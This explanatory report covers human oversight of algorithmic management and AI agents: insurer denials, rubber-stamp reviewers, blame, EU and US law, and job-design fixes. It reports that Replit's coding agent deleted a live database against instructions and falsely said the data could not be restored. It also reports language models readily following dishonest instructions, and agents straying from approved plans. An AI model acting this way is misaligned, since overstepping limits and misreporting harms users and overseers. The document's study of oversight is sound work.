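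The "90 per cent error rate" that posts online often attribute to nH Predict covers only denials that patients appealed. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, traces the figure to the complaint, which alleges that about 90 per cent of appealed denials were reversed but that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. On those figures, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals, and we would not know how many of the other 99,800 denials were wrong.

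Figures for Medicare Advantage as a whole are more reliable. In 2023 its insurers denied 3.2 million requests to approve care in advance. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12 per cent of the denials, and more than 80 per cent of those appeals succeeded. Insurers therefore changed roughly one denial in ten, or over 300,000. Some of these reversals were only partial, as the American Council on Science and Health's *The AIgorithm That Said No* notes of the following year's appeals. The share reversed is far below 90 per cent of all denials, and it covers decisions made with and without algorithms.

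### An experiment with three kinds of manager

*Algorithmic Management with Human Oversight* (Schauer, Schikowski and Schnurr, 2025) describes a controlled economic experiment designed to compare how people, software, and software with a human reviewer handle the same management decisions. It covers decision quality and workers' trust in each arrangement. Preliminary findings suggest that adding human oversight to algorithmic management can improve both. The published abstract gives no figures, so we don't know how large the improvement was or whether human managers alone did even better.

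This is one of the few studies that compare the arrangements directly. Its result is more encouraging than Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that, on average, a person and an AI system together do worse than the better of the two alone. But trust is weak evidence that a reviewer corrects anything, since workers may trust a decision more because a person has approved it, even if that person approves everything.

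The design also does not test whether time pressure and agreement targets, as in the cases above, affect how well reviewers correct decisions. Reviewers might improve decisions when they have time to think and no agreement target, but not when they have 50 seconds and a target to meet. To find out, the researchers would need to split the oversight group in two and impose the time limit and target on only one half.

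### Signs of a real review

The time spent on each case is the easiest sign of real review to measure. A complaint against Cigna, another American insurer, alleges that a system called PxDx let its doctors deny claims in batches, at about one a second. If the allegation is true, the doctors can't have reviewed individual claims, even if they signed the denials, because nobody can read a medical file in a second. A longer time is weaker evidence that a reviewer examined the case, because the file may have been open on the screen while the reviewer did something else.

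Whether a reviewer can correct a decision also depends on what she looks at. Under EU guidance quoted by Zwenneblog (2022), a Dutch blog, a decision is no longer purely automated if a person reviews it and takes other factors into account. For a driver suspected of fraud, those might include his explanation or a call to the customer. If the reviewer sees only the fraud score and the rule that produced it, she can check whether the software followed the rule but not whether the driver cheated. Access to other evidence isn't enough either, since a doctor may have the medical notes in front of him and still cite the prediction.

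A reviewer's authority to reverse a decision is hard to judge from an organisation chart. The call-centre staff in Human Rights Watch's account had little such authority. NaviHealth's case managers could ask for more days, but they said each request put their jobs at greater risk. It therefore helps to find out what happened to the last few reviewers who often disagreed with the software.

The share of decisions that reviewers change seems to be the most direct sign of whether they correct automated decisions. But as with developers' approval rates, a careful reviewer and one who changes the wrong decisions can have the same rate. To tell them apart, someone has to re-examine some of the decisions they changed and some they left alone.

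The result is easier to interpret when reviewers have overturned no decisions at all. A reviewer who has confirmed every decision she was shown has missed every mistake the software made in them, however many there were. This is why it counted against Uber that it did not tell the court how many drivers its staff in Krakow had cleared after its software flagged them. The company could have provided that number.

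## Who is held responsible when something goes wrong, and what does the law require?

A company that has a person check its software's decisions can blame that person when the checks fail. If a reviewer at a delivery platform confirms a false fraud flag, the record shows her name, but not who gave her two minutes for each case or who scored her on agreeing with the software.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can get the blame despite having had little control over the failure. Elish calls this person a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs the blame, but this protects the technology and the organisation behind it at the operator's expense.

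One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. They made serious errors, but years of automated flight had also given them little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, a problem with automation that Bainbridge had described in 1983. Blaming only the pilots ignores the role of the people who designed their job.

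Experiments on driving suggest that people blame a machine less than a person when both have made mistakes. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) gave participants invented cases in which a person and a machine shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. When only one of them had made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the person or the machine.

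Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, had participants judge hypothetical cases in which a driver gets warnings from a device. Participants gave the device a share of the responsibility when it used AI, but not when it was purely mechanical, although they considered both to be mere tools. The AI also got more credit when the driver avoided an accident than blame when he didn't. So AI support may take some responsibility away from the person in charge, but more readily when things go well. Because the evidence comes from hypothetical driving cases, it is only a rough guide to how a manager would treat a warehouse picker.

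Doctorow thinks companies often create such scapegoats on purpose. In his example, a hospital buys an AI to read scans, then dismisses most of its radiologists and keeps a few to check the results at a speed nobody can sustain. They sign the diagnoses, so they take the blame for a missed tumour. Doctorow calls this kind of job an "accountability sink", a term from the writer Dan Davies.

### The summer reading list

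In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times carried a summer supplement that recommended 15 books. Ten of them didn't exist, although the list credited them to real authors such as Isabel Allende. The Philadelphia Inquirer ran the list too. A freelance writer had used AI to compile it for King Features, a company that sells ready-made pages to newspapers, and hadn't checked the result. He accepted full responsibility, and King Features stopped working with him.

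The writer deserved some of the blame. He could have looked up the 15 titles in perhaps 15 minutes and removed any of them. But he had also produced much of the 64-page supplement by himself, and nobody in the Sun-Times newsroom reviewed it before it went to print. The paper had recently lost about a fifth of its staff to buyouts. The case therefore supports part of Doctorow's argument, since neither the syndicate nor the newspapers had added any check besides the writer.

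Naming a person to check an AI's work is still useful if she has the time to check it and the authority to reject it. When a radiologist can study a scan properly and overrule the AI's finding, having to sign the result gives her a reason to look closely, and the patient knows whom to ask for an explanation. If she has only a few seconds for each scan, her signature shows that she was on duty but is little evidence that she checked the finding properly.

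Blaming the wrong person can also lead to more mistakes. In an invented example, a company's only checker misses ten serious errors a year, which do €100,000 of harm to customers. A second checker would cost €60,000 and catch all ten. If the company has to pay for the harm, hiring the second checker saves it €40,000. If it can instead blame the first checker and replace her for €20,000, hiring the second checker would cost €40,000 more than replacing the first. The company decides how many checkers to hire, and it will hire enough only if it has to pay for the harm.

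Responsibility is harder to divide in some cases. In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver was looking at her phone instead of the road. Federal investigators blamed her inattention but also criticised Uber's safety culture. The company had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving and cut the crew from two people to one. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

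The Uber safety driver had the power to brake, so Elish's term "moral crumple zone" doesn't fit her perfectly. But Sterz and colleagues use almost the same job as their example of work that makes a normal person's mind wander. Uber could have predicted the lapse, and a second person in the car might have prevented the death.

### Letting the machine cheat

People who direct an AI can also use it to avoid feeling responsible. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this in a series of experiments, *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025). Participants rolled a die and earned more money for reporting higher numbers. When they reported the rolls themselves, about 95 per cent were honest.

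Other participants delegated the reporting to a machine. About 75 per cent stayed honest when they had to give it an explicit rule for each number, and about half did when they chose examples for it to learn from. In a final group, who set a dial between accuracy and profit, only 12 to 16 per cent chose honesty. Turning the dial towards profit let people get false reports without giving an openly dishonest instruction, such as to report a 3 as a 6.

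In further experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for human agents or for language models. The models were far more likely than the humans to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Specific prohibitions made the models refuse more often but usually didn't stop the cheating altogether.

The lies were small, and nobody risked a job or a fine, so the figures probably exaggerate how often people would cheat at work. The models are also well out of date. But the effect of vague goals doesn't depend on the model, and employers routinely set vague goals. A manager who tells a scheduling agent to "minimise idle time" never has to decide that someone should miss a break, and an investigator may later find no instruction that looks improper.

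### From the user to the vendor

When a person directs an AI at work, she, her employer and the AI's vendor usually share responsibility for what goes wrong. If a developer approves a command without reading it and the coding agent deletes a shop's customer records, her employer can discipline her. But the shop will normally claim against the employer, because most legal systems make employers liable for what their staff do in the course of their work. The employer can then try to recover the money from the vendor. Its chances depend largely on their contract, and vendors' standard terms often limit their liability.

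A company can't escape responsibility by treating its AI as a separate party. After Air Canada's website chatbot wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. The principle is important because a chatbot has no money and nobody can punish it.

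A new EU directive on product liability will change the vendor's position in Europe. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and it applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. People who suffer injury, damage to their property or loss of personal data can claim from the maker of a defective product without proving that the maker was careless. Companies can't claim under the directive, and it doesn't cover lost sales, so the shop in the example would still have to rely on its contracts.

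### From the worker to the platform

In AI-directed work, the worker who directly causes harm may have had no say in the decision that led to it. For example, a delivery app might give a courier 12 minutes for a trip that takes 15, and he jumps a red light and knocks somebody down. If he is an employee, his employer will normally have to compensate the victim, but if he is self-employed, the claim usually falls on him or his insurer, even though the platform set the time. A court may reasonably hold him partly responsible either way, because he chose to jump the light.

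A lot therefore depends on whether a worker counts as an employee. MindLounge's *Is the algorithm your boss?* (2026) gives official estimates that 28.3 million people in the EU worked through platforms in 2022, that 93 per cent of platform workers are formally self-employed, and that about 5 million may be self-employed only on paper. (The figure of 43 million platform workers, which many articles give as a current total, was a forecast for 2025.)

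Courts disagree about who is an employee. The UK Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that Uber's London drivers were "workers", a British category between employee and self-employed that carries a right to the minimum wage and paid holiday. An Amsterdam appeal court reached the opposite conclusion about similar drivers in January 2026, and France's highest court reversed its earlier position in 2025 after Uber changed its app, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*.

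Subcontractors add another party. A food delivery platform may pay a smaller company to employ the couriers, while the platform's software still assigns the orders. If a courier complains to his legal employer, that company can't change the app. Germany's Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the states, has suggested requiring platforms to employ their couriers directly. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) supports the idea. The federal government was considering such a requirement in May, according to DLA Piper's *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)* (2026).

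The EU's Platform Work Directive is less drastic. It requires member states to give people who work through such intermediaries the same protection as those who deal with the platform directly, where appropriate by making both the platform and the intermediary liable.

In October 2026, seven Chinese government departments published draft rules that would apply to both platforms and the labour outsourcing companies they work with, according to China Daily's *Draft steps to better protect gig workers* (2026). The rules would protect people who work under a company's management but don't fully meet the criteria for employment, and would regulate algorithms. Xinhua's *China proposes new labor protections for gig workers* (2026) reports that the public could comment until 8 November.

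The last party is the vendor that sold the software. In *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) argue that employers should remain responsible for software they buy, while vendors should also answer for its flaws. This seems right, because employers and vendors control different things. A vendor can correct a formula that counts toilet breaks as idle time, but only the employer can decide not to dismiss anyone over the result.

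### When an AI agent does the hiring

Andon Labs legally employs the people whom its agent Luna manages, so they know which company to sue over an unlawful schedule. It is less obvious whom a worker could sue on RentAHuman, a website where AI agents post small tasks, choose people to do them and pay them afterwards. More than 776,000 people have signed up, according to the site. An Iranian lawyer who joined out of curiosity discusses the legal problems in the JURIST commentary.

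An agent isn't a legal person, so it can't be a party to a contract. The lawyer lists three parties who might be responsible: the developer who built the agent, the company that owns the account and the website. The law is clearer on this than the commentary suggests. Nearly all US states have adopted an electronic transactions statute that allows software to form a contract without human review and treats the software as a tool of whoever uses it. If a company's agent offers $20 for a photograph of a shop front, that company has probably made the offer, but the worker still has to find out which company it was.

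The lawyer also argues that workers who follow an agent's detailed instructions have a stronger case for being employees, because they have less room for their own judgement. That may be true of someone who works for one agent every day, but it is less convincing for a single ten-minute errand, since customers also give detailed instructions to self-employed plumbers.

The lawyer's most troubling example is a crime in which a user asks an agent to learn a particular person's daily routine. The agent pays one worker to note when somebody leaves a building each morning, a second to photograph an address in the afternoon and a third to record which car is parked outside a house at night. None of the workers knows that they are helping to track a person, but the user does, so he can be held responsible if the police can find him.

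Responsibility would be harder to assign if the user had set only a broad goal and the agent had chosen the surveillance itself. Criminal guilt generally requires intent, knowledge or recklessness, and the user may have had none of these. This is worrying because people in the dial experiment cheated most when they could leave the details to the machine. A court might still find it reckless to give an agent money and a goal without limits, but courts have had little chance to decide such cases.

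### Who has legal protection

Most of the laws on this subject protect people whom software directs or judges. The table applies five of them to three typical workers.

| Law | Developer with a coding agent | Employed warehouse picker | Self-employed courier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Article 22 (EU) | No | Only against significant decisions by software alone | Only against significant decisions by software alone |
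| AI Act, high-risk duties (EU, from December 2027) | Usually no | Yes, if AI monitors or evaluates him | Yes, if AI monitors or evaluates him |
| Platform Work Directive (EU) | No | No | Yes, once it is in national law |
| Warehouse quota laws (some US states) | No | Yes, at large employers | No |
| Digital work systems law (New South Wales) | Only if software allocates her work | Yes | Yes |

These laws give the developer little protection because no software evaluates her. They also do little for the people who depend on her code, since none requires her to read an approval prompt. Those people have to rely on contracts, ordinary liability for carelessness and industry-specific rules. The AI Act's strictest duties do cover some jobs in which a person directs AI. For example, a recruiter who uses AI to filter applications is using what the Act calls a high-risk system, as the think tank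 FEPS explains.

### A person must make the decision

Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has protected people from decisions that rest "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary, if a law allows it or if the person explicitly consents. All three exceptions require safeguards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can also demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

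The word "solely" weakens the rule, because a company can add a reviewer who confirms everything and then claim that a person decided. This was in effect Uber's defence in the Amsterdam case about its Krakow staff. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the loophole in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to lend. By the same reasoning, a fraud score that reviewers nearly always follow might count as an automated decision.

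In August 2026 the Dutch privacy regulator fined Uber €824,990,000 for breaking Article 22 of the GDPR and for telling drivers too little about its automated decisions, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that the case began with complaints from 171 French drivers. The regulator found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's software could suspend drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and that persistently low ratings could end in permanent deactivation. *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Uber has appealed and that its three earlier Dutch fines also remain unresolved.

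A fine of this size gives other platforms a strong reason to involve people in deactivations. It does less for the drivers, because the money goes to the state and the regulator imposed the fine four years after the period it investigated ended.

The Platform Work Directive goes further than Article 22. It requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, or any other equally harmful decision. The directive doesn't cover the many smaller decisions that can have a similar effect over time. *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work* (Wang, 2026) describes freelancers who remain on a marketplace for months while invitations from clients gradually stop. If a search ranking moves a freelancer from the first page to the tenth, her account stays open and she may never find out about the change.

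### The reviewer must be able to disagree

Requiring a person to make the decision achieves little if that person can't realistically reject the system's output. The EU's AI Act addresses this in two articles. Article 14 requires companies that make high-risk systems to design them so that an overseer can understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Employers must also tell workers and their representatives before starting to use a high-risk system at work.

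Together, the two articles cover much of what Sterz and colleagues mean by causal power and epistemic access. They barely address fitting intentions, since an employer could meet the training requirement and still reward reviewers for agreeing with the software. "Support" could include enough time, but neither article sets a minimum time per case, so a court may have to decide whether 50 seconds is enough.

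The duties for high-risk systems were to apply from 2 August 2026. MindLounge reports that EU amendments postponed them until 2 December 2027 for AI systems used to hire and manage workers. Even then, the duties won't cover some of the software that directs people, because the Act applies only to systems that meet its definition of AI. A scanner that follows an engineer's fixed rules may not meet it, however closely it controls the picker. Allocating tasks also counts as high-risk only if it depends on people's behaviour or personal characteristics. Sending a picker to the nearest shelf probably doesn't count, but using AI to score his speed does.

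The Platform Work Directive may protect reviewers more strongly than the other laws here. It requires platforms to have enough staff to oversee their automated systems and to give those staff the authority to override them. It also protects the staff from dismissal or discipline for doing this job. Under a similar rule in American health insurance, naviHealth's case managers could have asked for more days with less fear of losing their jobs.

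Rules from California's privacy agency define human involvement in a decision in more detail. A person counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret the software's output, considers it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Starting in January 2027, a business that uses the software for significant decisions about workers, such as dismissals, must meet extra duties to inform them if nobody meets that standard.

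### Reasons and replies

Workers can't challenge a decision they don't know about. Article 9 of the Platform Work Directive requires platforms to tell workers, by their first working day, which automated systems monitor them or make decisions about them. Article 11 gives them a right to an explanation and a contact person. If a worker asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to reply in writing. These rights would help people like the deactivated drivers in California who said Uber or Lyft gave them no reason.

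Article 10 requires platforms to assess the effects of their systems at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved. This is systemic oversight in Gaube and colleagues' sense, because it can reveal that a formula is unfair to everyone. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes a case in which a Bologna court found a fault of this kind in Deliveroo's software in 2020. The software reduced workers' access to shifts if they had missed work, even when they had been ill or on strike. A reviewer checking one courier at a time might have found that the software had applied its rule correctly in every case.

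The directive also bars platforms from processing data about a worker's emotional state or private conversations, and from predicting whether someone will join a union or a strike.

Its other main part is a presumption of employment. If the facts suggest that a platform controls someone's work, the platform has to prove that the person isn't an employee. Earlier drafts listed specific signs of control, but the final text leaves them to member states, as *A window of opportunity at risk* explains. The same app could therefore count as an employer in one country but only as a marketplace in another.

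### Four countries out of 27

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026) reports that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so on time. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of it, and about ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans. According to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026), unions fear some governments will use the opportunity to weaken existing labour laws.

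The delay matters because a directive binds governments, and workers generally can't enforce it against a private company until it becomes national law. A courier in Vilnius may now have a right to a written reply, while one in Berlin has to rely mainly on the GDPR and existing German law. Simet and Bacciarelli, who call for quicker action, counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published a draft. The EU's Court of Justice can fine governments for such delays, and in 2025 it fined Germany €34 million for being late in putting a whistleblower directive into national law.

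The directive covers only work through digital platforms, so even full compliance won't help the warehouse picker. The European Commission wants to fill part of this gap with a Quality Jobs Act. In *The EU Quality Jobs Act*, Angene (2026) lists five areas the act may cover, including algorithmic management and subcontracting, and notes that the Commission might not propose new measures in all of them.

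At the end of November the Commission still hadn't adopted its proposal. Roxana Mînzatu, the commissioner in charge, hoped it would do so in early December, according to Aloisi and De Stefano. The Parliament and member states would then have to agree on a text, so new rights for pickers are probably years away. Aloisi and De Stefano want the law to include independent human review and a duty to suspend harmful systems.

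### Limits on speed

Privacy law has little effect on how fast people must work. Aloisi and De Stefano point out that a system can handle personal data lawfully and still set unreasonable targets. France's highest administrative court, for example, could rule on Amazon's idle-time indicators without deciding whether the pace was safe.

Some American states regulate the pace of work more directly. California's warehouse quota law, in force since 2022, requires large employers to give each worker a written description of any quota and the possible consequences of missing it. Employers may not enforce a quota that prevents workers from taking breaks, using the toilet or following safety rules. Workers who think a quota breaks this rule can ask for their own speed data from the previous 90 days. New York, Minnesota, Washington and Oregon have since passed similar laws.

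These laws apply whether or not the software uses AI, so they cover even a simple scanner. But they don't set a maximum speed or require a person to review a dismissal. A company can also dispute whether it has quotas. In 2024 California fined Amazon $5.9 million for failing to give workers at two warehouses written notice of their quotas. Amazon appealed, arguing again that it has no fixed quotas.

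California's legislature also tried to regulate dismissals. In 2025 it passed the "No Robo Bosses Act", which would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline, dismiss or deactivate workers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that October because he thought its notice requirements were too broad and would cover even harmless tools. Its sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, introduced a new version in early 2026. In New Jersey, unions are campaigning for a bill against AI discrimination and surveillance outside working hours, according to the campaign's website, FAIR Act NJ.

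In February 2026, the parliament of New South Wales, Australia, passed a health and safety law on "digital work systems", a term that includes algorithms, AI, automation and online platforms. Businesses that use these systems to allocate work must ensure, as far as reasonably practicable, that doing so doesn't put workers' health and safety at risk. They must consider whether the system leads to unreasonable workloads, excessive monitoring or tracking, or discrimination.

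This law comes closer than the others to covering the picker's whole situation, because it deals with the pace of work and applies whether or not the software counts as AI or the worker counts as an employee. It also lets union officials with the right permit inspect a system if they suspect a breach. The law doesn't define how many picks an hour are unreasonable, so inspectors and courts must decide case by case.

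## Which changes to the work make oversight more effective?

A law can require employers to give reviewers authority and keep workloads reasonable, but someone still has to design jobs that let people use that authority. Car makers, airports and software companies have tried several ways to do this. Few of their methods have good evidence from work with AI, and some of the changes below are only proposals.

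### Consulting workers about the design

People who will work under a system can often predict where it will go wrong. A warehouse picker could have told the designers that his scanner needed a button to report a blocked aisle.

*Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* (Milanez, OECD, 2025) reports an experiment on this kind of consultation at three German manufacturing firms. Workers, managers and representatives of the works council, an elected body that speaks for employees, took part using a simulated management system. Changes to the simulation could affect both the firm's productivity and the quality of the workers' jobs. According to a summary by Ukraine's National Repository of Academic Texts, participants used the simulation to explore different design features, then tried to agree on one set in a group discussion.

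The groups agreed on designs that they thought would keep the productivity gains and improve the jobs. Aloisi and De Stefano cite the experiment as showing that consultation achieved both. That claim is too strong, because the participants were judging a simulation, and people who have just negotiated a compromise may be inclined to think well of it. A firmer test would be to run the agreed design at some sites and the supplier's standard version at others, then compare output, errors and strain after several months.

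Milanez also wants larger studies in more industries and countries. Germany is a good place to start because employers there generally need the works council's agreement before introducing technology that monitors staff. Most couriers have no such body to negotiate for them.

Deutsche Telekom has used a similar approach with real systems. Its management and works council have reached several agreements on digital technology since 2016, and have produced a manifesto on AI and a digital roadmap (Haipeter et al., 2024). The case suggests that a large employer can keep consulting its works council for years, but it doesn't show how many errors this prevented.

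Consultation can also be too narrow or too late. TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD, reports in *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* that 63 per cent of firms in the OECD's survey of employers said they consult workers, but that they mainly consulted managers. Aloisi and De Stefano argue that workers have no real influence if they hear about a system shortly before their employer installs it, and the two want collective bargaining to cover the system's design.

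### The right to stop the line

In a Toyota car plant, a worker who notices a fault can pull a cord or press a button beside the assembly line. This sets off a light and a tune to alert the team leader, who has until the car reaches the end of that workstation, often less than a minute, to deal with the problem. That section of the line stops only if the leader can't do so in time, and it stays stopped until the fault is fixed. The team then looks for the cause so that the fault doesn't come back.

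In 1984 Toyota and General Motors reopened a closed GM plant in Fremont, California, and rehired most of its old workforce. Under GM, the plant had a reputation for poor quality, and managers expected the line to keep moving even when a car was faulty. Toyota's methods included a cord that workers could pull to stop the line, and the plant's quality soon rivalled that of Toyota's Japanese plants. But Toyota also changed the training, the teams and the relationship with the union, so we can't say how much of the improvement came from the cord.

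A warehouse could give its pickers a similar power by adding a key to the scanner for reporting problems such as a blocked aisle. Pressing the key must also pause the clock, or reporting the problem will lower the picker's rate. A supervisor has to answer quickly and have the authority to change the route. The software must then stop sending anyone to that aisle.

Suppose that without the key, the software sends ten more pickers to the blocked aisle, and each loses 12 minutes, as the first one did. The warehouse loses 132 minutes. With the key, the first picker waits two minutes and a supervisor spends five minutes closing the aisle in the software, which adds up to seven minutes. The key saves 125 minutes, so it would still save time overall if 17 of every 18 presses were false alarms that each wasted seven minutes.

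A platform would need more staff to answer couriers' calls. If 1,000 couriers each press a call button once in a five-hour shift, the platform gets an average of 200 calls an hour. At three minutes each, these would keep ten people fully occupied, and the platform would need a few more to prevent a queue. The cost of these staff may help explain the "stone walling" that Tech Policy Press' *Lessons from Regulating Automated Management* says platform workers meet when they appeal a decision or ask for help.

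It would be safer to let one worker stop a single instruction but not the whole system, and to suspend the rule behind an instruction after several similar reports until someone has reviewed the rule. If one picker could halt the routing software, the whole warehouse would have no instructions, and an ambulance service can't pause at all without a backup method.

Applying the car plant's method to warehouses and platforms is a proposal, and the evidence from car plants may not apply there. A loose car door is easy to see, but a bad route may become obvious only after several trips. Collecting reports also isn't enough if nobody acts on them, as the London Ambulance Service showed.

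### Approving a plan and enforcing it

People who direct an AI usually have the power to stop it, but they make too many decisions with too little information. Asking them to approve plans addresses both problems. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single commands, which suggests that they read the plans.

An agent may not follow its approved plan, so a stronger design would turn the plan into permissions. If a developer approves a plan to edit three files for the payment page and run the tests, software outside the AI model would allow only those actions. If the agent then tried to delete old records, it would have to ask her, and she would probably notice the request because it would be one of the few she saw that day.

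Agents often need to make unplanned changes partway through a task, so a narrow plan would bring back many of the prompts. A vague plan, such as one to "change whatever is necessary", would permit almost anything. A company could measure how many faulty plans people catch by inserting a harmful step into some plans, as Anthropic did with commands.

### Permissions that match the risk

An agent doesn't need a person's permission for everything. The table shows how a software team might divide up the checking.

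| Action | Can someone undo it? | Who checks it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read an ordinary project file | Nothing to undo | Nobody |
| Edit code that has a saved history | Yes, in seconds | A person, after the work |
| Install an outside component | Only partly, as it may already have copied data | Software, then a person if the component is new |
| Email customers | No | A person who sees the text and the recipients |
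| Delete live customer records | Only from a backup | A person, after a trial run that lists the records |

In the earlier example of 1,000 prompts, ten were dangerous. Suppose the new rules automatically allow 900 actions, including one of the dangerous ones. The developer now sees 100 prompts, nine of them dangerous. If she catches only 5 per cent of the dangerous ones, as Anthropic's testers did late in their sessions, she stops 0.45 on average, slightly fewer than the 0.5 she stopped before. If having fewer prompts raises her rate to 17 per cent, she stops 1.5. If she does as well as the participants in Yan's experiment who saw only the actions a model referred to them, she stops 4.9.

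The rules help only if people use the time they save to review the remaining actions more carefully. Even in the best case, about half of the dangerous actions get through, so automated checks should still cover the actions that people approve.

Who writes the rules also matters. In Yan's experiment, the people who wrote their own rules did worst. A team that knows its systems would probably do better but would still struggle to foresee every case, because the same command can clear a test folder or wipe a live database, depending on where the agent runs it.

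### Actions that people can undo

If people are bad at catching a mistake beforehand, it helps to let them correct it afterwards. Suppose a developer refuses 14 per cent of wrongful deletions when asked to approve them, and the other 86 per cent go ahead. If the system keeps deleted records for 30 days and somebody notices and reverses nine out of ten of these deletions in that time, only 8.6 per cent of all the wrongful deletions become permanent.

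In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it not to change anything. The agent also told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he was able to restore it from a saved copy. Replit then started to separate test databases from live ones automatically.

A saved copy doesn't help if the AI agent can delete it too, and people can't take back a leaked password or an email that customers have already read. A short delay before actions like these can help, such as holding an email for ten minutes before sending it.

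Platforms could apply the same idea to deactivation. Reopening a courier's account doesn't give back the income he lost while it was closed. If a platform had to pay him his average earnings while it investigated, a mistake would cost him much less, and the platform would have a reason to finish quickly. It could still suspend him at once when customers might be in danger. This too is only a proposal, and it would sometimes mean paying people who had committed fraud.

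### Planted errors

Airports have long tested luggage screeners with software that adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of an ordinary bag. After the screener responds, she learns that the weapon was a test. This method, called threat image projection, gives screeners practice at finding things that almost never appear and lets the airport measure how many they find.

An employer could do the same with invoices, code or fraud flags. The results would also let it estimate how many real mistakes a reviewer misses. If she catches a share *s* of the planted errors and finds *r* real ones, the work probably contained about

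*r* / *s*

real errors. Suppose she catches 12 of 20 planted errors, or 60 per cent, and finds 30 real ones. There were probably about 50 real errors, so she missed 20.

Twenty tests give only a rough estimate. The 95 per cent confidence interval for her catch rate runs from 36 to 81 per cent, which implies between about 37 and 83 real errors. The estimate also assumes that the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. They may well be easier, because whoever invents them can include only the kinds of mistakes they have thought of.

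Planted errors could also replace the agreement targets that push reviewers to confirm the software's decisions. A delivery platform could give its reviewers some flagged accounts that a careful investigation had already cleared. A reviewer who confirmed every flag would get all of those wrong. The platform would also need to include proven fraud cases, or its reviewers could score perfectly by clearing everyone.

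Testing reviewers with planted errors takes up their time, and somebody must make sure that the errors never take effect. If managers punish every miss, reviewers may start rejecting sound work to be safe. It seems fairer to tell reviewers that the tests exist and to use the results mainly to adjust workloads and training. Anthropic used planted commands to measure how closely people were checking, but we can't tell from the results whether regular tests would make people check more closely.

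### Making the checking worth doing

Even when a job gives people the power and knowledge to catch mistakes, it can be so dull that they stop trying. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held workshops with four groups of people from psychology and computer science. Participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 41 student answers to each of two exercises. That left them less than 15 seconds per answer, while a warehouse picker working at 200 items an hour has 18 seconds per item.

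Many people checking the AI's grades tried to review every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They felt better about looking for the kinds of answers the AI tended to over-score, or about concentrating on borderline grades. Some focused on answers that were easy and enjoyable to grade, which makes the job more pleasant but probably catches fewer mistakes.

Each group then built a paper model of the screen it would like to use. Participants wanted to know what they were responsible for and how the AI reached its grades. They also wanted to make a meaningful contribution and to exchange ideas with other overseers and the AI. Faas and colleagues drew 12 design considerations from these wishes and from SMART, a theory of work design in which good work is stimulating, lets people master something, gives them autonomy, connects them with others and makes tolerable demands. The suggestions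 are well grounded, but we can't know from paper models whether they would help people catch more errors.

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, October 2026), by some of the same researchers, followed a real oversight job for three months. Eight tutors on a university statistics course oversaw an AI assistant that helped the 159 students with their exercises. The tutors read anonymised conversations and each gave feedback on at least five a week. If every student had one conversation a week, the tutors commented on about a quarter of the conversations.

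One of the researchers sat in on 12 weekly meetings, and the team held two workshops and gave the tutors four questionnaires. The tutors mostly found the work tolerable and felt free to do it in their own way. But they disliked that it was repetitive and that they lacked contact with students and each other, and they couldn't tell whether their feedback changed anything.

For the last weeks of the study, the researchers made six changes to the screen. A filter let tutors choose which conversations to read, which made the work more interesting. Another change let them share conversations with each other, and they valued the sense of community so much that they wanted to include the students. The tutors still doubted that their feedback mattered.

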